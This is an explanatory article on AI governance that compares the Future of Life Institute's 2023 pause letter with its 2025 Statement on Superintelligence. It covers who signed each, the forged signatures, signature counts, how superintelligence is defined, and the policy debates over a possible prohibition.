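# FLI's 2023 Pause Letter and 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, and How They Are Confused

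## The two appeals and who signed them

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that has worked since 2014 on the largest risks from new technology, chiefly artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Its president is Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and its executive director is Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. FLI has published open letters for most of its existence. In two of them, the pause letter of March 2023 and the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, it asked for a halt to some part of AI development. People confuse the two partly because FLI organised both and many people signed both, but FLI asked for different things in each and had different reasons for writing them.

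### March 2023: the pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most powerful language model on the market, on 14 March 2023. Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The rest of the letter, nearly 600 words, consists of argument and policy. The signatories described labs racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand or reliably control. They also quoted OpenAI's remark that independent review might "at some point" be important before training future systems, and replied that the point had come.

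FLI's staff wrote the pause letter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), they consulted Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and the heads of several AI-focused NGOs. The other signatories learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign it.

Accounts differ on how soon after GPT-4 the letter appeared because it has two dates. It is dated 22 March but became public on 29 March. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer*, a notice from Mila, the institute Bengio founded, gives 29 March as the day he signed. *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023), published the same day, puts the letter two weeks after GPT-4. "A week after" is right when counting from the date on the letter, as FLI does when it marks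 anniversaries.

No major lab paused. A year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Elon Musk, the most famous signatory, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time of the letter, according to O'Brien (2025) in the Associated Press article *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*. Some of the people behind the letter had wanted something besides the pause. When the six months ran out, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the Future of Life Institute, said in the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) that he had supported the letter to make experts' fears known and to see how people responded. By that measure, he thought the results were "mindblowing". This motive is much more prominent in the second appeal.

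### October 2025: the Superintelligence Statement

Two and a half years later, several leading companies were openly trying to build superintelligence, roughly AI that far outperforms every human at nearly every mental task. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was calling his firm a "superintelligence research company". Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, listed OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind as labs actively pursuing superintelligence.

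FLI released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports the work and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable. It is 30 words long, with a short context note above it and no list of policies.

Aguirre told TIME that the organisers wanted an appeal aimed specifically at superintelligence because they believed it could arrive in as little as one to two years. "Time is running out," he said. That estimate was aggressive; other forecasters put the date much later, or doubted that current methods would get there at all. Aguirre also argued that the only thing likely to stop the companies was a widespread realisation, at every level of society, that people did not want superintelligence. He thought most people already believed this and lacked only the freedom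 to say so.

TIME reported that the organisers kept the Statement minimal to attract a broad and diverse set of signatories, and its 30 words gave potential signatories very little to object to. Steve Bannon, the strategist close to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed it, though it is hard to imagine them agreeing on the pause letter's paragraph about regulators, liability and public funding. Aguirre did not think signatures would be enough, and told TIME that meaningful change would take regulation. Tegmark told O'Brien the plan was to stigmatise the race to superintelligence until the US government steps in.

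### Who signed which

The table covers the people whose names come up most often in connection with the two appeals, plus two less famous repeat signatories.

| | Pause letter (2023) | Superintelligence Statement (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | signed | signed |
| Stuart Russell, AI researcher | signed | signed |
| Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple | signed | signed |
| Yuval Noah Harari, historian | signed | signed |
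| Daron Acemoglu, economist | signed | signed |
| Emad Mostaque, AI entrepreneur | signed | signed |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla, SpaceX and xAI | signed | did not sign |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | did not sign | signed |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | did not sign | did not sign |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | did not sign | did not sign |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | did not sign | did not sign |

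FLI's list of prominent signatories to the pause letter includes all seven people marked "signed" for 2023. For the Statement, the launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on* (Hardin, 2026), names Bengio, Russell, Wozniak, Harari, Acemoglu and Hinton. FLI's newsletter from the same month, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, names Mostaque.

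Hinton is the person most often mistaken for a signatory of the pause letter, since he became the public face of AI risk within weeks of its publication. He left Google at the start of May 2023 to speak freely, and coverage of his departure overlapped with coverage of the letter. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reports that he did not sign. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* gives his reason: he told CNN that he did not think the United States should stop its progress when other countries, such as China, would continue.

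It is harder to prove that the company heads did not sign, but the evidence is good. Meyer (2023) reports in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that Altman and Hassabis were among the leading figures who did not sign the pause letter. Amodei is missing from FLI's list of prominent signatories. The heads of two much smaller labs, Stability AI and Conjecture, are near the top of that list, so FLI is unlikely to have left out the head of Anthropic if he had signed. Tegmark told O'Brien that he had written to the chief executives of all the major US developers about the Statement and did not expect them to sign. In 2026 the forum post *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* was still urging Musk, Hassabis, Amodei, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg to sign it, which implies that none of them had.

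Three DeepMind researchers appear on the list of signatories to FLI's 2023 pause letter. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had signed the 2025 Statement by the day it launched.

Amodei has since signed a different appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", which could be mistaken for one of FLI's two texts. More than 1,200 employees of the leading labs signed it in July 2026, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down now. Amodei's signature is no evidence that he backs a pause or a prohibition.

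### The statement that was not FLI's

Much of the confusion over Altman, Amodei and Hassabis comes from a statement that a different nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), published on 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter. The 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not ask anyone to stop anything. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed it, as did Hinton, Bengio and Russell. Musk and Wozniak did not, Meyer noted, and neither did anyone from Meta.

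More executives signed the CAIS statement, probably because it requested no specific action. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and Meyer remarked drily that CAIS had dealt with this by dropping the pause altogether. Signing did not restrict what a company could do later. A report that "the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the AI letter" is correct only if it refers to the CAIS statement, not to either FLI appeal.

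FLI seems to have learned from CAIS. Dan Hendrycks, CAIS's director, defended its single-sentence statement by arguing that longer ones can bury the core message and that people "might object to small details". TIME reported similar reasoning behind the 30 words of FLI's Statement. In their introductory notes, both organisations call their text a "succinct statement" and say they want to make "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures now hold the view it expresses. A reader who half remembers a very short AI statement signed by Hinton and Bengio could be thinking of either.

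### The false names of 2023

For its first few days, the pause letter also carried fake signatures. Gorrell covered the episode as it happened in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*. Before the press embargo lifted, Altman and Bill Gates were at the top of the list, and Altman appeared to be calling on his own company to stop work on its next model. Aguirre confirmed to Gorrell that both signatures were fake and said that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting. Altman's name then reappeared, along with that of the rapper Ja Rule. FLI stopped displaying new names at a little over 1,100 but kept collecting them.

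Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, citing the Guardian, reported that the roughly 1,800 names on the list at the start of April also included Xi Jinping, China's president, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun publicly opposed the letter, but Smithsonian Magazine still counted him as a signatory a month later. FLI says in its FAQs that somebody shared the embargoed letter on social media and that people "maliciously" added names before FLI was ready to publish it widely.

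The forgeries do not affect the table above. A Reuters reporter confirmed Musk's and Mostaque's signatures at the time, and Tegmark vouched for Bengio's and Harari's. Six months later, Bengio, Russell, Wozniak and Harari all gave FLI statements as signatories. Some doubt remains about the many lesser-known names on the early list. Perrigo wrote that TIME could not verify every signature, and people working in AI told Gorrell that the list was nearly impossible to vet. Altman and Gates, whose forged signatures were at the top of the list, both later signed the CAIS statement.

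### Counts and dates

Both lists have stayed open, so a signature count means little without its date.

| Appeal | Signatures | Date of the count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | more than 1,100 | 29 March 2023 | Fortune (2023) |
| Pause letter | 27,565 | 5 May 2023 | Future of Life Institute, PDF of the letter |
| Pause letter | more than 30,000 | 21 September 2023 | Future of Life Institute, press release |
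| Pause letter | 31,810 | 2026 | Future of Life Institute, live page of the letter |
| Statement | more than 700 | 22 October 2025, at launch | TIME |
| Statement | more than 15,000 | 22 October 2025, later that day | Future of Life Institute, newsletter |
| Statement | almost 65,000 | end of October 2025 | Future of Life Institute, newsletter |
| Statement | 71,390 | undated | Future of Life Institute, the Statement's own site |
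| Statement | 134,015 | 2026 | Future of Life Institute, live page of the letter |

The two 2026 figures come from a page that also lists an item dated 24 March 2026, so they are no older than that. The undated count of 71,390 includes 5,000 signatures that the campaign group Ekō gathered with the same petition. Assuming the counter only goes up, this count must date from between the end of October 2025 and the time the counter reached 134,015. The pause letter got most of its signatures in six weeks and has gained few since. Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters*, an index that does not yet include the Statement, already lists the pause letter at 31,810.

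The Statement passed that total within about ten days and now has more than four times as many names. The difference reflects wider reach, not a fourfold rise in expert support. Members of the public can sign either text, and a short one signed by a prince and several pop stars spreads further.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched the Statement on 22 October 2025. The Associated Press, Fortune and TIME covered the launch that day, and FLI's newsletter from that month gives the same date. FLI's website, however, lists the Statement under 22 September 2025, which may be the day somebody set up the entry, though FLI does not explain it. The website also now dates the launch press release 27 March 2026, although the release opens with the word "Today" and announces the launch.

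## What was to stop: models beyond GPT-4, or superintelligence

The pause letter asked labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, which was already on sale. The Superintelligence Statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which no AI system had reached and which companies hoped to build "in the coming decade". A lab that kept training models more powerful than GPT-4 would breach the pause letter's request but could comply with the Statement for years.

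### The line at GPT-4

The 2023 Pause Letter said that halting work on systems "more powerful than GPT-4" did "not mean a pause on AI development in general", only a step back from the race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models". It said research should continue but focus on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy.

The letter does not say how to measure whether a system is "more powerful" than GPT-4. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published two days after the letter became public, paraphrased the request as a pause on "models larger than GPT-4" and suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy for power. A pause could then apply to every run above some threshold, but FLI did not propose one, and OpenAI had not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4. Systems already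 on the market could stay there. FLI described the labs affected as "a very small pool of actors".

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that trend held from March 2023 to the end of 2026, matching GPT-4 now takes less than a fiftieth of the original computation. A fairly small new model can therefore be powerful enough to cross the letter's line but too small to cross the line in the FAQs, and more than a few actors can now build one.

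The word "superintelligence" appears in the 2023 letter only in the notes, in the title of a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. But the worry is in the main text, where the signatories asked whether we should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". This was one of the motives for the letter, but its request was to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4.

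### What counts as superintelligence

The 30-word Statement does not define superintelligence. FLI defined it in the context note directly above the Statement, more loosely in its press release, and differently again to TIME. Fortune's reporter used a fourth definition. The table lists these four definitions alongside FLI's 2023 description of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most mental work.

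| Source | Term | Compared with whom | At which tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, context note | superintelligence | significantly outperforms all humans | "essentially all cognitive tasks" |
| Hardin, press release | superintelligence | outperforms all humans | "most cognitive tasks" |
| TIME, citing the organisers | superintelligence | surpasses "human performance" | "all useful tasks" |
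| Nolan, in Fortune | superintelligence | could exceed the intelligence "of all of humanity" | not specified |
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 FAQs | AGI | competitive with "humanity's best" | "almost any task" |

A system that beats every human at 60% of cognitive tasks and is poor at the rest would count as superintelligence under the press release's "most", so a prohibition would already apply to it, but it would fall far short of the context note's "essentially all". The definition in TIME is stricter about tasks, since plenty of useful work is physical, but vaguer about people, because "human performance" could mean the average person's or the best person's. Fortune's definition sets the highest bar if it means everyone's intelligence combined.

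The context note is the best candidate for the real definition because signatories had it in front of them, while FLI wrote the press release for journalists.

Superintelligence is supposed to be a higher bar than AGI. Scher and colleagues define AGI as performing at human level across all cognitive domains and superintelligence as being substantially smarter than humans at all of them, and they say AGI would probably come first. FLI's wording does not always preserve that order. The 60% system would be superintelligence under the 2025 press release but would not be AGI under the 2023 FAQs.

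Max Tegmark, FLI's president when the Statement came out, blames some of the confusion on hype. In a debate about the Statement with Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, Tegmark said that companies had stretched the meanings of "AGI" and "superintelligence" (transcript in Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*). He cited a paper he had written with Yoshua Bengio and others that scored GPT-4 at 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 at 57%. Ball said he had kept both terms out of the Action Plan because it was so hard to know whether people using them meant the same thing.

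### Four cases

The verdicts below apply each text as written, using the context note's definition unless the table gives another. They do not take into account that the 2023 signatories asked only for a pause of at least six months.

| Case | Pause letter | Superintelligence Statement |
|---|---|---|
| A small model weaker than GPT-4 | not covered | not covered |
| An ordinary frontier model released in late 2026 | covered | not covered |
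| A model that proves famous open problems in mathematics but trails people at other tasks | covered | not covered; arguable under the press release |
| A training run or self-improvement programme aimed at superintelligence that has not reached it | covered if it trains anything more powerful than GPT-4 | depends on the meaning of "development" |

The 2023 letter would still cover the training of a new frontier model, even if it is only an incremental update that helps people with spreadsheets, because the letter's threshold stayed at GPT-4 while the industry moved on. The 2025 statement would not, since it covers only superintelligence.

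An AI that excels at mathematics is harder to classify. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher who signed the Statement, stressed that it concerns AIs that "aren't limited to math and coding" but can also out-think people in persuasion, hacking and politics. Tegmark would also allow narrow systems that excel at one thing. He is enthusiastic about AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any person, and considers it a controllable tool. But Ball asked him about a broader system that has largely solved mathematics, codes and reasons about law better than anyone alive, and speeds up AI research itself. Ball thought such a system might well be harmless, and wondered how anyone could deny that it was superintelligent. If superintelligence means outperforming people at "essentially all" tasks, one can deny it as long as the system still does badly at enough other things.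 If it means outperforming them at "most" tasks, the answer depends on how one counts tasks, and there is no agreed list.

The last case depends on an ambiguity in the Statement, where "development" can mean the work or its completion. Suppose a lab sets AI agents to redesign its training methods, with superintelligence as the declared goal. If development means the whole effort, the lab is in breach on the first day, and so are the companies that already advertise that goal. If it means the step that brings superintelligence into existence, the lab is in breach only at the final training run, which it may not recognise as final until it is too late.

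In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi and signed the Statement, gave a reading between these two. He took it to forbid any action with "a substantial chance of being the proximate cause" of superintelligence. On that reading, a lab's stated aims matter less than its chance of producing superintelligence, and an experiment that is acceptable one year could be forbidden the next. The context note somewhat supports the wider reading, since it describes the signatories as people who "oppose a rush to superintelligence", and a rush is an activity, but FLI did not specify which reading of the operative sentence it intended.

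Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. The company wrote that it was "not there yet" but was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, so what to stop is now a practical question. FLI's leaders have objected to the effort to build such a system as well as to the result. In June 2026, Anthony Aguirre, by then FLI's president and chief executive, warned of a "runaway to superintelligence" in Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026) and welcomed the companies' growing recognition that "certain developmental pathways" needed a pause or slowdown. In November, Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quoted him as telling Anthropic to "immediately stop the drive for RSI" and to push for laws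 that would make its competitors stop as well.

That demand is Aguirre's own. The FLI page also promotes *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which he and Tegmark signed. A hurried reader could mistake it for a third FLI appeal, but its contact addresses belong to the Center for AI Safety. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while trading on a reputation for safety, but it requests neither a pause nor a prohibition. FLI's page quotes a line about curbing the company's "political influence" that is missing from the text on the statement's own site. None of this amends the 2025 Statement, but it does show that FLI's two leaders now want to restrain work that is still short of superintelligence.

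### Would a prohibition stop ordinary AI research?

The Statement does not call for stopping AI, although Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter. FLI opened the context note by praising AI tools, and Hardin wrote that the signatories wanted controllable tools "rather than slowing down AI development". Krishnan had also said that he did not expect even AGI any time soon, and Mowshowitz pointed out that if superintelligence is that far off, a ban on building it should have little effect on AI over the next few years. By contrast, Mowshowitz wrote that the pause letter, which he had declined to sign, was "absolutely, 100%" a call for restraint on new frontier models.

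Krishnan's label makes more sense as a prediction about enforcement, and Ball, whose criticism Krishnan was endorsing, gave an argument for it. Ball wrote on X that he would have "remained silent" if the signatories had simply said never to build superintelligence. He objected to the condition "until proven safe" because he did not see how existing research could proceed under such a rule. That phrase was Ball's own; FLI asked for scientific consensus, among other things.

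In his debate with Tegmark, Ball argued that a ban would need a legal definition of superintelligence, which would probably cover systems that people would want. He thought officials would end up picking a model generation. With GPT-5 on the market, for example, they might allow GPT-6 and forbid GPT-7. He also argued that researchers can't establish that superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it and testing them in confinement. Under a ban, only a specially approved group could do that, giving it a monopoly, perhaps a global one run by governments. The condition for ending the ban would then depend on work that the ban forbids. A permanent ban would not have this circularity, which may be why Ball said he minded it less.

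The people who replied to Ball mostly defended the Statement's vagueness. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was surprised, because he had assumed FLI added the conditions to win over people like Ball. He had signed because he found the Statement "basically common sense", and he agreed that it was not a detailed policy. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that people can usefully declare a shared value first and work out plans afterwards. He also asked why even the version Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark gave the example of child labour, which he thought campaigners were right to want banned before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

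This is a fair defence of signing the Statement, but it does not identify which research would have to stop. Ball replied that child labour is far easier to regulate, and he has a point, because an inspector can find out how old a worker is.

Tegmark gave a more substantial answer in the debate, saying that the law need not define superintelligence. According to Cognitive Revolution's transcript, he proposed something like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which makes companies show that a drug's benefits outweigh its harms before they sell it. AI companies would have to show, for instance, that a powerful system would not help terrorists make biological weapons or overthrow the government. Checks would be light for translation software and heavy for the most capable systems. He expected only the race to superintelligence to slow noticeably, because nobody could yet make the safety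 case for it.

Ball pointed out that this was a licensing regime rather than a ban, and Tegmark more or less agreed. Unlike a ban on superintelligence, a licence to launch would apply to many models far below that level, and it would let a company train superintelligence in-house as long as it never released it. Elsewhere in the debate, Tegmark said that no one should be allowed to build superintelligence before it can be controlled, which is closer to what people signed.

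Ball also worried that a licensing body might reject a useful model because it threatened jobs, even if every member agreed that it would not take over the world. Tegmark conceded that this could get very political, and that signatories had quite different reasons for signing. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, seemed to care most about losing control, while many faith leaders seemed to care most about human dignity.

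### One prohibition in detail

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. At a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), they presented a draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, to show how the Statement's prohibition could work in practice. Ball's prediction can be checked against this proposal.

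The main limit is on training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | free |

Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone could already download in 2025, took roughly four and five times as much computation as the ceiling allows. People could keep using them, but nobody could train similar models again. Any cluster of more than 16 top-end chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

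The agreement would also ban some research, because better algorithms would otherwise make the ceiling ineffective. Inspectors would check that the permitted mid-sized runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", and they think the halt might last decades.

Ball's prediction holds up fairly well. He expected a ban to stop the model generation after next, and this one would stop the next generation, along with much of the research behind it. He was wrong if he meant that a ban would stop all existing research. Small-scale training and narrow applications such as self-driving cars would continue. Work on alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) would have to continue, because one suggested condition for lifting the ban is a years-long record of success in that field.

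They do not fully escape Ball's circularity, though. They want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, so alignment researchers would have to establish that record on weaker ones, and Ball doubts that anyone could learn from those whether the results carry over to superintelligence. Another condition they suggest is a "globally-monitored AI development project", which looks a lot like the single approved builder he feared.

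This is one plan, from people at the strict end of the debate, and signing the Statement did not mean endorsing it. Mowshowitz, who did sign, expected that any reasonable ban would barely affect AI development for some years, at least if the critics were right that superintelligence was distant. But the plan's ceiling is low because of a problem that a more lenient regulator would also face. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and a system can't be tested for superintelligence until it has been built. A regulator would have to limit something measurable beforehand and leave a margin for error, so a ban on superintelligence would probably also stop some models that are not superintelligent. The obvious thing to measure is training computation, which FLI also suggested in 2023 for deciding which models were beyond GPT-4.

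## Pause or prohibition: who was to act, for how long, and what would end it

FLI's 2023 pause letter named who should pause, set a minimum length and suggested how to use the time. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence did none of these things, but it set two conditions for lifting the prohibition it called for.

| | Pause letter (2023) | Superintelligence Statement (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | "all AI labs", or governments if the labs are too slow | nobody named |
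| Minimum length | six months | none |
| Maximum length | none | none |
| Use of the time | writing shared, audited safety protocols | not specified |
| What ends it | time, once at least six months have passed | scientific consensus on safety and control, together with strong public buy-in |

### Labs, governments or nobody in particular

The pause letter called for a pause that was public, verifiable and joined by "all key actors". In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute guessed that the labs would like to pause but felt competitive pressure to keep training. A public commitment from all of them would relieve that pressure.

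The 2023 letter called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. FLI did not explain what it meant by "quickly", but no major lab paused, so on any reading the request soon passed to governments. On 12 April, two weeks after the letter became public, FLI published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), which offered policymakers recommendations "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call".

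The Statement begins "We call for a prohibition", without naming anyone to impose it. A company can decline to build superintelligence but cannot prohibit it, so the word implies government action. The Statement does not specify whether one government would be enough. By thezvi's account, Dean Ball thought that without global coordination somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, but he feared that such coordination might create a global monopoly. Someone replying to Ball pointed out that countries already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power in this way. FLI's 2023 policy paper had cited such precedents, including the ban on biological weapons.

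### At least six months

The pause letter called for a pause of "at least" six months, which set a minimum but no maximum, so the pause had no expiry date. Six months ended on 22 September 2023 counting from the letter's date, or a week later counting from its publication. The letter gave no length for the fallback moratorium, though FLI presumably meant it to last at least as long as the pause it would replace.

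FLI was not consistent about how long the pause would last. In the FAQs, it dropped "at least" and described a pause "for 6 months". When people worried that other countries would catch up, it replied that six months was too short for that, which is a good answer only if the pause ends roughly on time. Yet in the same FAQs, FLI wrote that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". A lab that wanted to comply could not have known whether to plan for six months or several years.

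During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter made this very high standard the purpose of the pause, not a condition for ending it. A lab could have stopped for six months, made no progress on the protocols, and resumed training, and it would still have met the letter's minimum term.

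### The policies that came with the pause

The pause letter also listed policies that developers and governments should work on "in parallel", while the Statement has no such list. FLI asked for new regulators, tracking of powerful systems and large pools of computing power, watermarking, auditing, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. *Policymaking in the Pause* turned most of this list into seven recommendations.

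| Subject | What FLI recommended in April 2023 |
|---|---|
| Auditing | accredited outside auditors certify high-risk systems before release |
| Computing power | developers complete a risk assessment before they get access to large amounts of it |
| Regulators | national AI agencies set thresholds, require impact assessments and enforce the rules |
| Liability | developers of general-purpose systems are strictly liable for the harm they cause |
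| Leaks | developers must watermark their models, which makes stolen copies easier to pursue |
| Safety research | any new national AI lab gives it at least 25% of its resources |
| AI-generated content | standards for tracing it, and laws that make chatbots disclose what they are |

FLI's seven recommendations left out the institutions for coping with disruption, arguably the hardest item on the original list. The recommendation on computing power is the closest to the pause. FLI wanted chips that could alert regulators to large unauthorised training runs, and a rule requiring them could have outlasted any pause. A government could have adopted all seven recommendations without any lab stopping work. FLI still argued for a pause because policymakers needed time. It conceded that six months might not be enough to put everything in place, but thought a pause would "hold the moving target still".

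### Two conditions, both required

The Statement's prohibition does not expire after a set time. It cannot be lifted unless scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be safe and controllable and the public also strongly supports it. Strictly speaking, "not lifted before" only rules out lifting the prohibition early, and does not oblige anyone to lift it once both conditions are met. Most readers will assume that it would then end, and that is probably what FLI meant.

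So the prohibition could in principle last a month or forever, and the signatories seem to expect different outcomes. In Hardin's press release, Yoshua Bengio talked about what it would take to "safely advance toward superintelligence", apparently hoping that the scientific consensus needed to lift the prohibition will come. The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far" and thought that, by definition, people could neither understand nor control it. If Fry is right, that consensus can never come and the prohibition will be permanent.

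FLI did not say who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, or what they would have to agree on. Ball pressed Max Tegmark on a version of this problem in their debate, as Shapira records in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball said that aviation regulators check things like the chemistry of the turbines against technical standards, rather than making a manufacturer prove that a plane won't crash. He could not see what the equivalent would be for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark answered that before a company may start building a nuclear reactor, it has to show by calculation that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. This comparison fits the Statement better than his comparison with drug approval, because permission is required before construction rather than before sale. But engineers can estimate how often a reactor's pumps or valves fail, and nobody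 has comparable failure rates for a superintelligence.

A reader commenting on thezvi's post doubted that any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both of the Statement's conditions. This is a little unfair as history, since people willingly bought cars and phones. But they bought them after they had been built, and the Statement requires public buy-in before development.

### How closely related the two appeals are

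The argument leading up to the 2023 request is the best evidence that FLI was asking for much the same thing both times. The Pause Letter said that labs should develop powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. It added that this confidence must be well justified, and greater for systems with larger potential effects. Applied to superintelligence, that standard is very close to the Statement's condition about scientific consensus. The letter also said that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", which anticipates the Statement's condition about public buy-in.

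Anyone who knew the pause letter only from two other FLI documents of that spring could reasonably think that the pause was conditional rather than for a set time. *Policymaking in the Pause* describes the request as a pause "until they have protocols in place" to ensure safety. The 31 March 2023 newsletter lists governance measures that FLI wanted in place "before AI labs train even larger models".

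Still, the sentence about confidence stated a principle. The request followed in a paragraph that begins "Therefore, we call on all AI labs", and it set a minimum length for the pause. FLI said in the newsletter that more than 5,000 scientists who had signed the Asilomar AI Principles, a 2017 set of guidelines for AI research, also held this principle, and that many of them now worked at the largest AI labs. If holding the principle meant requesting a halt, those people would have been asking their own employers to stop since 2017.

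If a lab had paused from April to October 2023 and then started training a larger model while most experts still doubted that the model was safe, it would have gone against the principle but met FLI's request to pause for at least six months. Under the Statement, a lab that resumed work on superintelligence amid the same doubts would be breaking the prohibition, however long it had waited.

### Is "ban" the right word?

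Two signatories of the Statement have described it in opposite ways. Stuart Russell, who also signed the pause letter, said in the press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose developers think it could cause human extinction. Mary-Anne Williams, who holds a chair in innovation at UNSW Sydney, wrote in Asia Times that the Statement was not "a temporary pause, as we saw in 2023" but an unequivocal call for "a global ban".

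Russell is right that the prohibition depends on requirements that somebody might one day meet, just as a law against selling unapproved drugs is not a ban on medicine. But his phrase "adequate safety measures" covers only half of the conditions, because public buy-in is not a safety measure. Even if every scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe, the prohibition would stay if the public still did not want it.

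Williams is right that developing superintelligence would be forbidden from the first day, with no end date, and that FLI did not request this in 2023. "Global" is her own addition, though a prohibition in only one country would leave everyone else free to continue. "Ban" on its own suggests something permanent, but Williams quoted the conditions for lifting it in her next sentence, so her readers could see that it was not necessarily permanent.

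FLI has tended to use the word "ban". In the press release that carries Russell's remark, Tegmark said that experts "want to ban it", and FLI put "Ban" in the headline of its October 2025 newsletter. The word is accurate as long as the conditions are stated with it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* used "moratorium", which is also defensible, since a moratorium need not have a fixed end. "Pause" fits worst, because a pause is supposed to end.

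### What the public has bought into

A poll that FLI published three days before it launched the Statement gives some idea of how far off "strong public buy-in" is. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the poll of 2,000 US adults, carried out between 29 September and 5 October. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning AI that significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. The description mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks, and respondents rated lists of each. They then said how companies should develop superhuman AI, if at all.

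| View on superhuman AI | Share |
|---|---|
| never develop it | 30% |
| develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
| ambiguous | 16% |
| develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 16% |

The top two rows make up the 64% that FLI publicised. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives the split between them. Transformer's publisher receives money from FLI. Hardin described the 64% as people who want to wait for "scientific agreement", but the answer as Bryson Gillette describes it does not mention scientists, and nearly half of the 64% said never. Those who said never would presumably support a prohibition, but not the conditions for lifting it.

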